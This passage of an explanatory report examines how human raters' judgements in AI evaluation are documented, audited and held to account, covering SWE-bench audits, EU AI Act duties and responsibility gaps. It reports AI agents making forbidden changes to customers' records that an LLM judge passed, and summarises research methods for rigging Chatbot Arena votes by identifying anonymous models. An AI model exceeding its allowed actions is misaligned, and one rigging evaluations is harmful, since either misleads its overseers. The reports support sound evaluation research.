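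A company may not want to write that down, but workers can record some of it themselves. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes how members of an African content moderators' union met weekly with PersonalData.IO between August 2024 and March 2025. Each member contributed what they knew about different companies, a data scientist combined the entries into a map, and the group checked it. A map like this might help a rater such as Katya work out who "the client" is, although workers can only record the parts of the chain they know.

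CrowdWorkSheets has 25 questions, which Díaz and colleagues answer for an imaginary project that labels 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The imaginary team selects raters who have experienced online harassment, so anyone reading the form knows that the labels don't represent the average user's view. The form also shows that the team removes raters who fail to mark certain tweets as toxic, which a reader couldn't learn from the labels alone. The team does this to keep out members of hateful communities, which is a reasonable aim, but it means testing raters against the team's own judgement while asking for theirs, a mixture that Coyne warns about.

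### Raters who state their standpoint

A form that covers a whole dataset can't show why one person gave one label. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried "reflexive annotating", in which raters say which parts of their background affected a judgement as they make it.

The researchers recruited 30 crowdworkers, who first named their ethnicity, gender and ability and noted how each had affected their lives. The workers then read two short advertisements, one for a secretary's job and one for beauty products. They rated each advertisement's fairness, highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each passage with the relevant parts of their identity and gave a brief reason. Five of them later gave hour-long interviews.

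Their answers contained information that a fixed demographic profile would leave out. One Black woman tagged a remark about male executives with her gender and a line in the beauty advertisement with her ethnicity. Another participant first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it required native English speakers and could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. A white man wrote that he sometimes found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities. A developer would want to know this before relying on his view of a racial insult.

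The exercise also demanded a lot of the raters. One recalled painful childhood memories, and another felt guilty about her advantages. Some withdrew from the task by writing very little, in one case just "Women". The tags could also mislead. One participant objected that an advertisement excluded people on low incomes but tagged the passage only with her gender. Participants took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, or about £4.80 for two texts. A longer job would cost less per text because raters need the introduction only once, but Arzberger and colleagues suggest using the method only for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

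The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that reflection improved anyone's judgement. Thinking about ethnicity and gender before reading may also have made raters look for ethnic and gender unfairness, which the researchers had deliberately put throughout the texts. Asking raters about their standpoint after they gave their ratings would avoid that problem.

### A record of one judgement

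Take the pharmacist who judged a model's answer about a child's medicine. A useful record of her judgement might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output and model | Answer 417, from the test version of 3 March |
| Question to the rater | Is this answer safe to follow? |
| Instructions | Medical guidelines, version 4 |
| What she saw first | The parent's question; she wrote her own answer before the model's appeared, and never saw the LLM judge's score |
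| Verdict | Unsafe |
| Reason | Gives a dose without knowing the child's weight |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Time | 10 minutes allowed, 6 used |
| Relevant expertise | Pharmacist who regularly dispenses children's medicines |
| Override | On 9 March, reviewer 22 changed the verdict to "safe" under version 3 of the guidelines, because the dose was "within the usual range" |

If the developer kept only the final label and the rater's profession, anyone checking the dataset would conclude that a pharmacist had approved the answer. The full record shows that she rejected it and that the reviewer who changed her verdict was using old guidelines. If version 4 tells raters to fail any dose given without a weight, she and the reviewer may not disagree about medicine. The developer should then look for other verdicts that the reviewer changed under version 3.

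The wording of the question matters because it shows that the pharmacist was giving evidence about safety, not deciding whether the model should discuss doses at all.

Expertise also has to fit the question. Díaz and colleagues cite Aroyo and Welty's finding that medical experts, when asked whether a text expressed a medical relation, were more likely than other people to say wrongly that it did, because they already knew the relation was true.

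A rater's reason ties her verdict to something she noticed, much as Dietz's nugget tool links each grading criterion to something an expert did. Her stated confidence is harder to use, because the Python programmers who judged assertions were about equally confident about correct and incorrect ones. A developer should compare a rater's confidence with her results before relying on it.

Software can fill in most of the record, and some fields, such as the instructions and the time limit, stay the same for a whole batch. The rater only has to add her verdict, reason and confidence. When several people judge an output, each person needs a separate record, and the rule used to produce the final label should also be recorded.

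### Objections to keeping more

Longer forms can mean unpaid work for raters. Díaz and colleagues cite a report that crowdworkers spent 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, including time looking for tasks. Another study they cite found that counting unpaid work lowered the median hourly wage on Mechanical Turk from $3.76 to $2.83. Suppose a judgement takes two minutes and writing a reason takes another 30 seconds. Asking for a reason every time makes the job 25% longer, while asking for a reason on one output in five makes it 5% longer. The developer should pay for that time, but may not if it pays by the item.

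Mei and colleagues accept that teams changing a model quickly may choose speed over thorough reporting. They ask such teams to state this trade-off openly.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because the details that explain a judgement can also identify the rater. Even if the pharmacist's name is removed, a colleague may recognise her from her specialism and workplace. Arzberger and colleagues warn of the "mosaic effect", in which pieces of data reveal something sensitive when combined. In the DICES dataset of chatbot conversations, for example, 13 raters were multiracial. Dividing them into two genders and three age groups would leave about two people in each category.

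Denton and colleagues recommend publishing both individual answers and overall statistics about raters' backgrounds. Linking each answer to the rater's background would let outsiders see, for example, that every rater from one group objected to a phrase, but it would also make raters easier to identify. One compromise is to publish results only for large groups and let outside researchers study the linked answers under a confidentiality agreement.

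A developer can also collect less data about raters. It rarely needs to know the political views of someone checking grammar, and its software can record that a judgement took six minutes without logging the rater's keystrokes. Kunilovskaya and colleagues say that reporting standards should not push researchers to gather sensitive data that is unnecessary or unsafe to hold.

Raters should know before they start what the developer will keep and who will see it. CrowdWorkSheets includes a question about whether raters can withdraw their data. Deleting an answer from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it, so a developer that offers withdrawal should explain this limit.

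Companies may also object that their guidelines are trade secrets. A detailed medical rubric can be expensive to write, and competitors could copy it. This is a fair reason not to publish the rubric, but it doesn't justify failing to record which version a rater used or hiding the purpose of the work from her. She needs to know whether she is applying the client's policy or giving her own opinion, and the company can explain that without naming the client.

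People may also fill in forms for show. In 2022 the main computational linguistics conferences introduced a responsible research checklist. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting scores, which had already been rising, went up slightly that year and then improved more slowly than before. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, and the data can't show what would have happened without it. But Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers.

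Records that software creates during the work are less likely to contain wrong figures than descriptions that people write months later, since even careful authors can make mistakes. Mei and colleagues offer a short description of their own study as a model. It gives their readers' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. The short description may describe an earlier round, but someone who saw only one set of figures would have no reason to question it.

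### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require some documentation of labelling, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into certain products that EU safety law covers. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because parents ask it about medicines, although the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

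The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says this was partly to give companies access to technical standards before they had to comply. Machinery will come under separate rules, which should carry over the high-risk requirements by August 2028, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains.

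Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, a high-risk system's training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The system's provider, usually the company that develops it, must use suitable practices to prepare the data, including annotation, labelling and aggregation. If the system involves no model training, these duties apply only to the testing data.

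Article 10 also covers the provider's assumptions about what the data measure. Suppose raters sort job applications into "strong" and "weak" to train a recruitment system. The label could stand for the employer's hiring policy, the raters' own opinions or a prediction of how well applicants would do the job. A provider that never decided which it meant would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

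Annex IV lists the technical documentation that the provider must prepare. The German engineering association VDE says this includes labelling procedures, though it mistakenly assigns the duty to prepare the documentation to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Annex 4* page also lists test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

These provisions don't specifically require a provider to keep individual votes, raters' reasons or a record of overrides. The provider of the recruitment system could describe its labelling procedure accurately and still be unable to say who changed an applicant's label from "strong" to "weak".

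## How can raters' judgements be audited?

When a record shows that a reviewer changed an applicant's label from "strong" to "weak", an auditor can ask whether the reviewer is reliable, whether the final labels are right, and whether the labelling process measures what the developer thinks it measures. Each question needs its own evidence, because careful raters can follow bad instructions and a majority vote can hide a careless rater's mistakes.

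### Testing the rater

The commonest test of a rater uses hidden items. The developer mixes questions to which it already has gold labels into her ordinary work and counts her mistakes. Suppose she gets 2 of 20 wrong. That is 10%, but her error rate over all her work could be very different:

- If she really made mistakes 1.2% of the time, she would have a 2.5% chance of making two or more in 20.
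- If she made mistakes 31.7% of the time, she would have a 2.5% chance of making two or fewer.

If a rater makes 2 mistakes on 20 test items, the usual 95% interval for her true error rate runs from about 1% to 32%. A developer who dismisses her on this evidence may be losing one of its best raters. With 20 mistakes on 200 items, the interval narrows to about 6% to 15%, but at two minutes an item the test takes more than six and a half hours.

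Suppose the developer dismisses any rater who makes two or more mistakes on 20 items. A rater who is wrong 5% of the time has a 26% chance of being dismissed, and one who is wrong 20% of the time has a 93% chance. If the developer gives those who fail a second set of 20 items and dismisses only those who fail both, these chances fall to 7% and 87%.

Researchers already report the uncertainty in error rates for machine judges. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) tested a pair of LLM judges that wrongly flagged 2 of 63 sound tasks, and reported an error rate of 3%, with an interval from 1% to 11%. When a human rater's income depends on an audit, the audit should report its uncertainty at least as carefully.

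The gold labels may also be wrong. If 2 of the 20 are, a rater who answers everything correctly also scores 18. Looking at the results item by item helps find these errors. When most raters with otherwise clean records fail the same item, the developer should recheck the item before blaming the raters.

Some questions have no independent answer. Suppose a developer's staff write the gold labels for whether 20 jokes are offensive, and a rater disagrees with three of them. Her score of 85% measures only how closely she agrees with the staff. If the developer hired her because it wanted to know how the jokes strike other people, the test penalises her for answers that tell the developer something new.

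Showing a rater the same item twice can reveal whether she contradicts herself, and it requires no gold label. Published research rarely reports this check. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting it. One researcher interviewed for the paper seemed never to have heard of it, asking, "Like, check over your own work?" There is also no agreed rule for how long to wait before showing an item again.

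A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had an LLM judge grade 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations twice. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks what happened to the customer's records.

Agreement with other raters is the easiest score to calculate and to misuse. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who treated every label with low agreement as a mistake and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. When many raters disagree about many items, it is more likely that the instructions are unclear or the items can't be answered, and rejecting people's work doesn't fix either problem.

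### How 82 bad problems got past three reviewers each

An audit of labels checks whether the answers in a dataset are right, regardless of who gave them. The best-documented case concerns SWE-bench, a set of programming problems released in 2023. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request that users submitted to one of 12 open-source Python projects and programmers later resolved. A model gets the report or request, along with the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Software then checks the model's fix by running tests taken from the original one, which the model never sees.

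Some of these tests required details that nobody could have guessed. One report said only that a program ignored a setting called "copy", but to pass, a model's fix had to issue a warning in the exact words the original programmers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't read.

In 2024 OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Its engineers first labelled 50 problems carefully, and candidates had to pass a test based on them. Three developers then separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject a valid fix.

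The harshest of the three ratings counted, so a single 2 or 3 was enough to remove a problem. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI accepted losing some good problems to be more confident in the rest. It selected 500 of the remaining problems, called them SWE-bench Verified, and published all the developers' ratings.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the problems were to blame. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

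| Flaw | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests insist on one way of writing the fix | 49 (35.5%) | The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions |
| The tests check things the description doesn't ask for | 26 (18.8%) | The description covers one fault and the tests cover three |
| Other | 7 (5.1%) | |

OpenAI describes the 59.4% both as problems whose tests reject correct fixes and, more broadly, as problems with flaws in the tests, the description or both. The broader wording is safer because the first two rows add up to only 54.3%.

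The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems chosen because o3 often failed them. Unfair tests make models fail, so this selection helped to find such tests, but the resulting rate is a poor estimate of how common they are among all 500 problems. Even if the other 362 problems were perfect, the 82 with unfair tests would make up 16% of a set labelled as verified by people.

Auditing only the problems that a model fails also misses flawed problems that it passes for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, its written reasoning mentioned the parameter that the tests required, which it had apparently memorised from the project's release notes during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of such memorised answers.

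All 82 flawed problems had passed three developers, any one of whom could have rejected them. If each developer had independently missed a given flaw 40% of the time, all three would have missed it only 6.4% of the time. But reviewers can miss the same flaw for the same reason. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) found problems in datasets of this kind that people had labelled clear even though essential information was behind a web link. A developer can click on the link but the model being tested has no internet access, so adding a fourth developer who also clicks on links wouldn't help.

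Human approval improved the set, but it couldn't guarantee that any particular problem was sound. In 2024 the developers flagged 61.1% of the problems for unfair tests, and removing the bad ones raised GPT-4o's score from 16% to 33.2%.

### What later audits of coding tests found

OpenAI had published each developer's ratings, so outsiders could use them in their own research. Aggarwal and Hu checked whether two LLM judges could spot unfair tests, using problems that all three developers had considered unfair and others that later audits had faulted. The judges caught 89% of the known bad problems and wrongly flagged 4% of the known good ones. These were mostly clear cases, so the judges probably do worse on borderline ones.

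The judges reviewed all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and both flagged the same 117 (23%). Aggarwal and Hu then had a model relax the tests on flagged problems and regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Relaxing tests also lets some bad fixes through. On problems that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed fixes passed when the model was forced to loosen the tests. The gap between 61% and 29% is therefore better evidence than the 61% alone.

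In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken.

Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and formed their own view before reading the automatic analysis, so its details could not anchor them. But they knew the task had looked suspicious, and if the filter missed a flaw, no engineer saw it.

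Different audit methods can find very different flaws. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an LLM agent compared each task's instructions, tests and reference solution without running any code, and flagged 161 tasks. A separate check of runs in which models had failed flagged 54 tasks, only 15 of which were among the 161. Either method alone would have missed at least 39 suspect tasks. The final version kept 642 of the 731 tasks.

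### Collecting the judgements again

Another way to audit a set of labels is to repeat the study that produced it. The ReproHum project coordinates such attempts for human evaluations in language technology. Anya Belz and colleagues described the project's early difficulties in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023). Only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and provided enough information to do so, even after they asked the authors for more. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected, which made it doubtful whether repeating those experiments was worthwhile.

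Good documentation helps but may not be enough to let others repeat an evaluation. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a test of software that detects errors in machine translations. The original paper described its experiment precisely, but the repeat still ran into difficulties and needed a great deal of help from the original authors. It also had to drop the Chinese half of the experiment and keep only the German half, for which it could find skilled raters. The new results generally supported the original conclusions, with some significant differences.

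*ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) repeated a study in which people ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts, and found much the same pattern. It could also reanalyse the original raw answers, which would have been impossible if the first study had published only averages.

Repeating a study with new raters can give a different result even if the first study was sound. Suppose raters preferred a model's answers in 60 of 100 comparisons, and new raters prefer them in 52 of 100. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The new raters may also have different tastes. An auditor can separate these explanations only by collecting more judgements and knowing who the first raters were.

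*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) added LLM evaluations to a round of repeat studies as a "sanity check". These are cheap to run, and a large discrepancy is worth investigating. But if the LLM's judgements are closer to the original raters' than to the new raters', the LLM may be making the same mistakes as the original raters.

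### Auditing the process

Raters can be consistent and still be wrong. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable, because it gives the same reading each time, but it isn't valid, because that reading isn't the person's weight. Harvey and colleagues argue that labelling is also measurement, and that developers check its reliability, usually through agreement between raters, but also need to check its validity.

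Measurement can be divided into four stages. A team defines the concept it cares about, turns the definition into instructions and a form, has raters apply them, and then questions the results. Comparing raters with one another won't expose mistakes made in the first two stages, because those mistakes affect every rater alike.

One interviewee, who had crowdworkers judge how clear websites' terms of service were, had to decide whether to remove the pages' formatting. Keeping it made the text hard to read, but removing it could hide that a clause was in tiny grey print. Raters who saw only plain text might agree perfectly on how clear a clause was, even if its formatting kept customers from reading it.

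Another team searched trial transcripts for sexual stereotypes of women. Raters found it hard to decide whether an interrupted exchange counted once or three times, so the team made the units of text longer, expecting raters to agree more. But three repetitions of "she wanted to have sex" then counted only once, although a jury may take more notice of a claim it hears repeatedly. The team knew it was giving up some validity for better agreement.

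Several kinds of validity give an auditor something definite to check. The examples here imagine a project that labels answers "harmful" or "safe":

| Kind of validity | What the auditor asks | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look right in a sample? | Harmless recipes carry the label "harmful" |
| Content | Do the instructions cover the whole concept? | They list insults and violence but not dangerous medical advice |
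| Convergent | Do the labels fit other sound labels for related ideas? | Answers that doctors consider dangerous are mostly "safe" here |
| Predictive | Do the labels predict what they should? | "Harmful" answers draw no more complaints than "safe" ones |
| Discriminant | Do the labels follow something irrelevant? | Long answers are "harmful" more often, whatever they contain |

Eight of the ten interviewees checked samples by eye but didn't write up what they found, so nobody else could use it. Harvey and colleagues suggest shared repositories where dataset users can report mistakes.

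Bad labels can look alike in the data but have different causes, including careless mistakes, unclear instructions, differences of opinion, and items that lack the information a rater needs. For example, nobody can reliably detect sarcasm from a transcript alone, and retraining raters won't change that. A "can't tell" button would let raters flag these items. A label can also be bad because of who or what produced it. If a developer wants to know what people prefer and a contractor submits a chatbot's choice, the label is bad even if the choice looks sensible.

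This framework draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers, all based in North America. It is a good list of where to look for problems, but nobody has yet shown experimentally that teams who follow it get better labels.

### Labels from before the argument

Im's study is a useful example of work that outsiders can inspect. It tested whether automatic graders detect when an AI agent breaks company policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that the airline's rules don't allow it to cancel. Two people independently labelled 120 conversations by answering three yes-or-no questions about each, without seeing the automatic graders' verdicts.

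| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 |
| Did it follow company policy? | 65%, then 74% on a second attempt | 0.31 on the second attempt |
| Was it right to change, or not to change, the customer's records? | 75% | 0.48 |

The two raters agreed so poorly on policy that they met, settled on a clearer rule and judged that question again. They still differed about at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations. They resolved these differences in another meeting and wrote down a reason for each decision.

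Im published the labels from before that meeting, the final labels and the reasons. If he had published only the 120 final labels, readers would not have known that more than half of the conversations had involved a dispute. With the original labels, readers can recalculate the results using either person's labels alone and check whether the conclusions still hold.

Im discloses that he was one of the raters and that the other was a colleague at the same organisation, so their meeting was hardly neutral. But his main finding depends little on borderline judgements. Agents had made 11 forbidden changes to customers' records, and the LLM judge passed all 11 conversations. The policy labels are much weaker. A grader that always answered "compliant" would have matched them about 69% of the time, slightly more often than any of the automatic graders did.

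### Anonymous voters

Auditors have very little evidence for assessing votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. The site can't easily test voters' knowledge, and one person may vote under several identities.

Hiding the models' names to prevent people from voting for a favourite doesn't stop a determined attacker. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) correctly identified which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. They could then alter the rankings with roughly a thousand votes in an offline simulation of the site. They worked with the site's developers on defences that make an attack more expensive, such as logins and tests to keep out bots.

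Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient method in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Any given model appears in only about 1% of contests, so an attacker who waits for the model they want to promote wastes a lot of time. But because the rankings depend on all the votes together, a model can also rise when its rivals lose to others. In tests on about 1.7 million past votes, they improved a model's rank with hundreds of new votes by rigging those contests too. Both teams showed that manipulation was possible, but neither showed that anyone had done it on the live site.

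A few dishonest votes can affect a ranking. If two models have split 2,000 honest votes evenly, 200 dishonest votes for one of them raise its share to 54.5%, which could easily separate models with close scores.

The usual tests of raters don't work well on sites where users vote between two models' answers. Slipping in a contest between a good answer and one that belongs to a different question would catch bots that vote at random, but not an attacker who votes honestly except when a particular model appears. Comparing each voter with the majority would flag some attackers, but also honest people with unusual tastes. A better signal is a group of new accounts whose votes are ordinary except that they always favour the same model.

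Honest votes can still produce a misleading ranking, and an audit of the voters alone would not detect the problem. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. They counted 27 versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Even versions of identical quality would get slightly different scores by luck, so publishing only the highest score exaggerates how good the model is.

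### Who should audit, and how a rater can object

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, scored its own models on it and then audited it. It knew the data best, but it had an interest in the outcome, because blaming the tests makes its models look better. Others could check its conclusions because the ratings were published. A vendor has a stronger conflict of interest when it audits labels it has sold, since finding faults may mean redoing the work without pay. The client or an independent auditor should at least examine a sample.

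An outside auditor needs each rater's answers under a code name, every version of the instructions, the hidden test items and their authors' names, and any overrides. She also needs the answers of raters the developer dismissed. If the developer has deleted those answers, the remaining raters will appear to agree more than the original group did. She should judge some items herself before she sees any labels. She should draw part of her sample at random, to estimate how common mistakes are, and part from suspicious cases, where she is more likely to find them.

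A rater who fails a hidden test item should see the item, the expected answer and the reason for it. Suppose a pharmacist fails an item because its author overlooked a warning about kidney disease. Someone other than that author should decide her appeal. If she is right, the developer should correct the expected answer and rescore everyone who answered the item, since other raters may have lost pay or work over it without complaining. Raters talk to one another, so the developer can't safely reuse an item after showing it to her and will have to write a replacement. The extra work is worthwhile because an uncorrected wrong answer would keep penalising the raters who know most.

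A rater who appeals after disagreeing with the staff about whether a joke is offensive can't prove her answer right, as the pharmacist can by pointing to a warning. But she can point to the question. If she was asked for her own view, the developer has no grounds for recording her answer as an error.

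## Who is responsible when a rater's judgement is wrong?

Sometimes a rater's label is wrong and nobody notices until it has done harm. Suppose a vendor tests a chatbot for its developer on 1,000 medical questions. One is the parent's question about medicine for a small child, again without the child's weight, and the chatbot gives a dose that is too high for many children. The rater is a generalist with four minutes per answer and no way to skip a question. The answer is clearly written and she sees no contradiction in it, so she marks it safe, and a reviewer passes her work. The developer releases the chatbot, and a comparison website publishes the chatbot's safety score of 96%. Months later another parent asks the same question and follows the answer, and the child ends up in hospital.

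### Explaining, blaming and paying

The family may want to know why anyone approved the answer, who is to blame for the illness, and who will pay for the treatment. The person to blame may not be the one who has to pay. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham retell a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, but his employer has to pay for the lost lives and property.

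*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) quotes a definition of accountability by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Someone is accountable if she has to explain and justify her conduct to a forum that can question her and pass judgement, and if she may face consequences. A rater can be accountable in this sense without having done anything wrong, since she may have a good explanation.

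*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the usual conditions for moral blame: a person must know the facts surrounding her action, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives. Rubel and colleagues add that she must have had some duty in the matter, even if only the general duty to take care, and that her action must be a key part of the explanation for what happened. Ignorance doesn't excuse her if she could reasonably have found out the facts.

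The generalist doesn't know that the right dose depends on the child's weight. She might have learned this from a quick search, though perhaps not in four minutes. She does know that she isn't a pharmacist, so she could have marked the answer unsafe as a precaution. But if her pay depends on matching gold labels, she could lose her job by doing that whenever she was unsure. She chooses her verdict but has no say in the chatbot's release, so she is responsible for the verdict in a way that she isn't for the child's illness.

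### Fifteen small mistakes

Suppose the developer releases any chatbot that scores at least 95%. Of the 1,000 answers, 55 are unsafe. The raters catch 40 of them, so the score is 96%, and 15 different raters each miss one of the remaining 15. If the generalist had caught hers, the score would have been 95.9% and the developer would still have released the chatbot. If all 15 had caught theirs, the score would have been 94.5% and the developer would have held it back. Each rater can truthfully say that her mistake didn't change the decision, although together their mistakes did.

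Assigning responsibility for a rater's wrong judgement is a version of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find one who is responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* that Nissenbaum counted it among four barriers to accountability, along with software bugs, people's habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to see what part key individuals had played.

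Despite this calculation, the generalist could still be partly responsible. She has no way of knowing how the developer uses her verdicts. If the developer reads every answer that raters fail and corrects the chatbot accordingly, one correct verdict from her could have saved the child, but her verdict hardly mattered if the developer looks only at the total.

Companies can also shift responsibility to one another. Arends reports that after Sama laid off more than 1,000 people in Nairobi, Meta said that Sama was their employer, and Sama said that it had complied with Kenyan law. That dispute was about how the companies treated workers, but they could respond to a wrong label in the same way. The vendor could say that it followed the client's instructions, and the developer could say that it paid for human review.

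Some people in the chain can foresee more than others, however. Suppose a trial shows that generalists given four minutes catch only 30% of dosing errors. A developer that gives them 20 answers with such errors should expect them to approve about 14, even though it can't predict which rater will miss which error, and it can hire pharmacists instead.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias argues that some machines create a "responsibility gap", where nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for what the machine does. With an ordinary product, the manufacturer hands control to the owner by supplying a manual that describes how the product will behave. An owner who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case, because the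 manufacturer can't predict what it will do and the owner can't control it.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If the system wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, Matthias thinks nobody can justly be blamed, provided its limits were clear beforehand. He considers having an expert confirm every diagnosis and accept responsibility for it, but objects that nobody needs the machine where an expert is available.

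That reply excuses the parent, who asked a chatbot because no pharmacist was there, but not the developer, which needed pharmacists only for a few days of testing. Matthias also says that statistics don't settle who is responsible, since knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But the developer was choosing between ways of testing, and the expected 14 missed errors are the right kind of evidence for that choice.

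Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias describes only one of four responsibility gaps. His is a gap in culpability, where everyone has a legitimate excuse. A gap in moral accountability arises when people can't explain a decision to one another because they don't understand the system they used, as when a doctor can't tell a patient why a program reached its diagnosis. A gap in public accountability arises when a public body owes citizens an explanation and can't give it for the same reason. A gap in active responsibility arises when people don't see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

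Large bureaucracies can produce all of these gaps without a machine that learns. In the dosage case, active responsibility is the kind most likely to be missing. The rater assumes that the reviewer knows about medicines, the reviewer assumes that the vendor chose suitable raters, and the developer sees a score above 95%. Each of them could explain what they did, but nobody thought it was their job to make sure that someone who understood doses had checked them.

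Some harms may have no culprit. Suppose pharmacists had tested the chatbot thoroughly, and it gave a wrong dose only when a parent used an odd phrase that nobody had thought to try. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such cases to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They think society can accept such failures if it keeps the risks as low as feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. Their objection is fair in general, but having someone who understands doses check them is clearly a reasonable precaution.

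### Blaming the nearest person

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation, whether or not anyone intended it to.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators wrote in a preliminary report that the software had misidentified the pedestrian. The car's built-in safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they didn't work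 when Uber's software was driving. The investigators also cited the driver's failure to brake. Elish points out that the driver became the focus before anyone had examined the rest of the system.

She finds a similar pattern in aviation. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure counts as the pilot's. A rating project can work the same way. If the vendor's contract promises four minutes of human review per answer and the generalist had four minutes, the vendor has met its contract and the only mistake on record is hers.

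Still, raters don't fit the idea perfectly. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, and her article concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. In her contrasting case, the Therac-25, the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, so the technicians largely escaped blame. A bad rating also tends to surface slowly, and newspapers are unlikely to learn the rater's name. The rater is more likely to take the blame inside the industry, if the vendor drops her and tells its client the problem is fixed. In public, the person nearest the harm is the parent, who may have ignored the small print about consulting a doctor.

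Good records can make it even easier to blame only the rater. Dietz is right to want a trace from each criterion back to a human action, but that trace identifies only the generalist who made the judgement unless the record also shows the time limit, the instructions and who set them.

### Hiding behind raters

A company can also use raters to avoid explaining its own decisions. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by analogy with mixing illegal cash into the income of an honest business. Adapted to the dosage case, their definition has five parts:

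1. The developer is morally responsible for whether the chatbot is safe.
2. It gives raters a part in deciding whether the chatbot is safe.
3. It presents the raters' verdicts as having some quality that matters, such as independence or reliability.
4. This hides how far the developer's own choices produced the result.
5. As a result, the developer fails to account properly for something it is responsible for.

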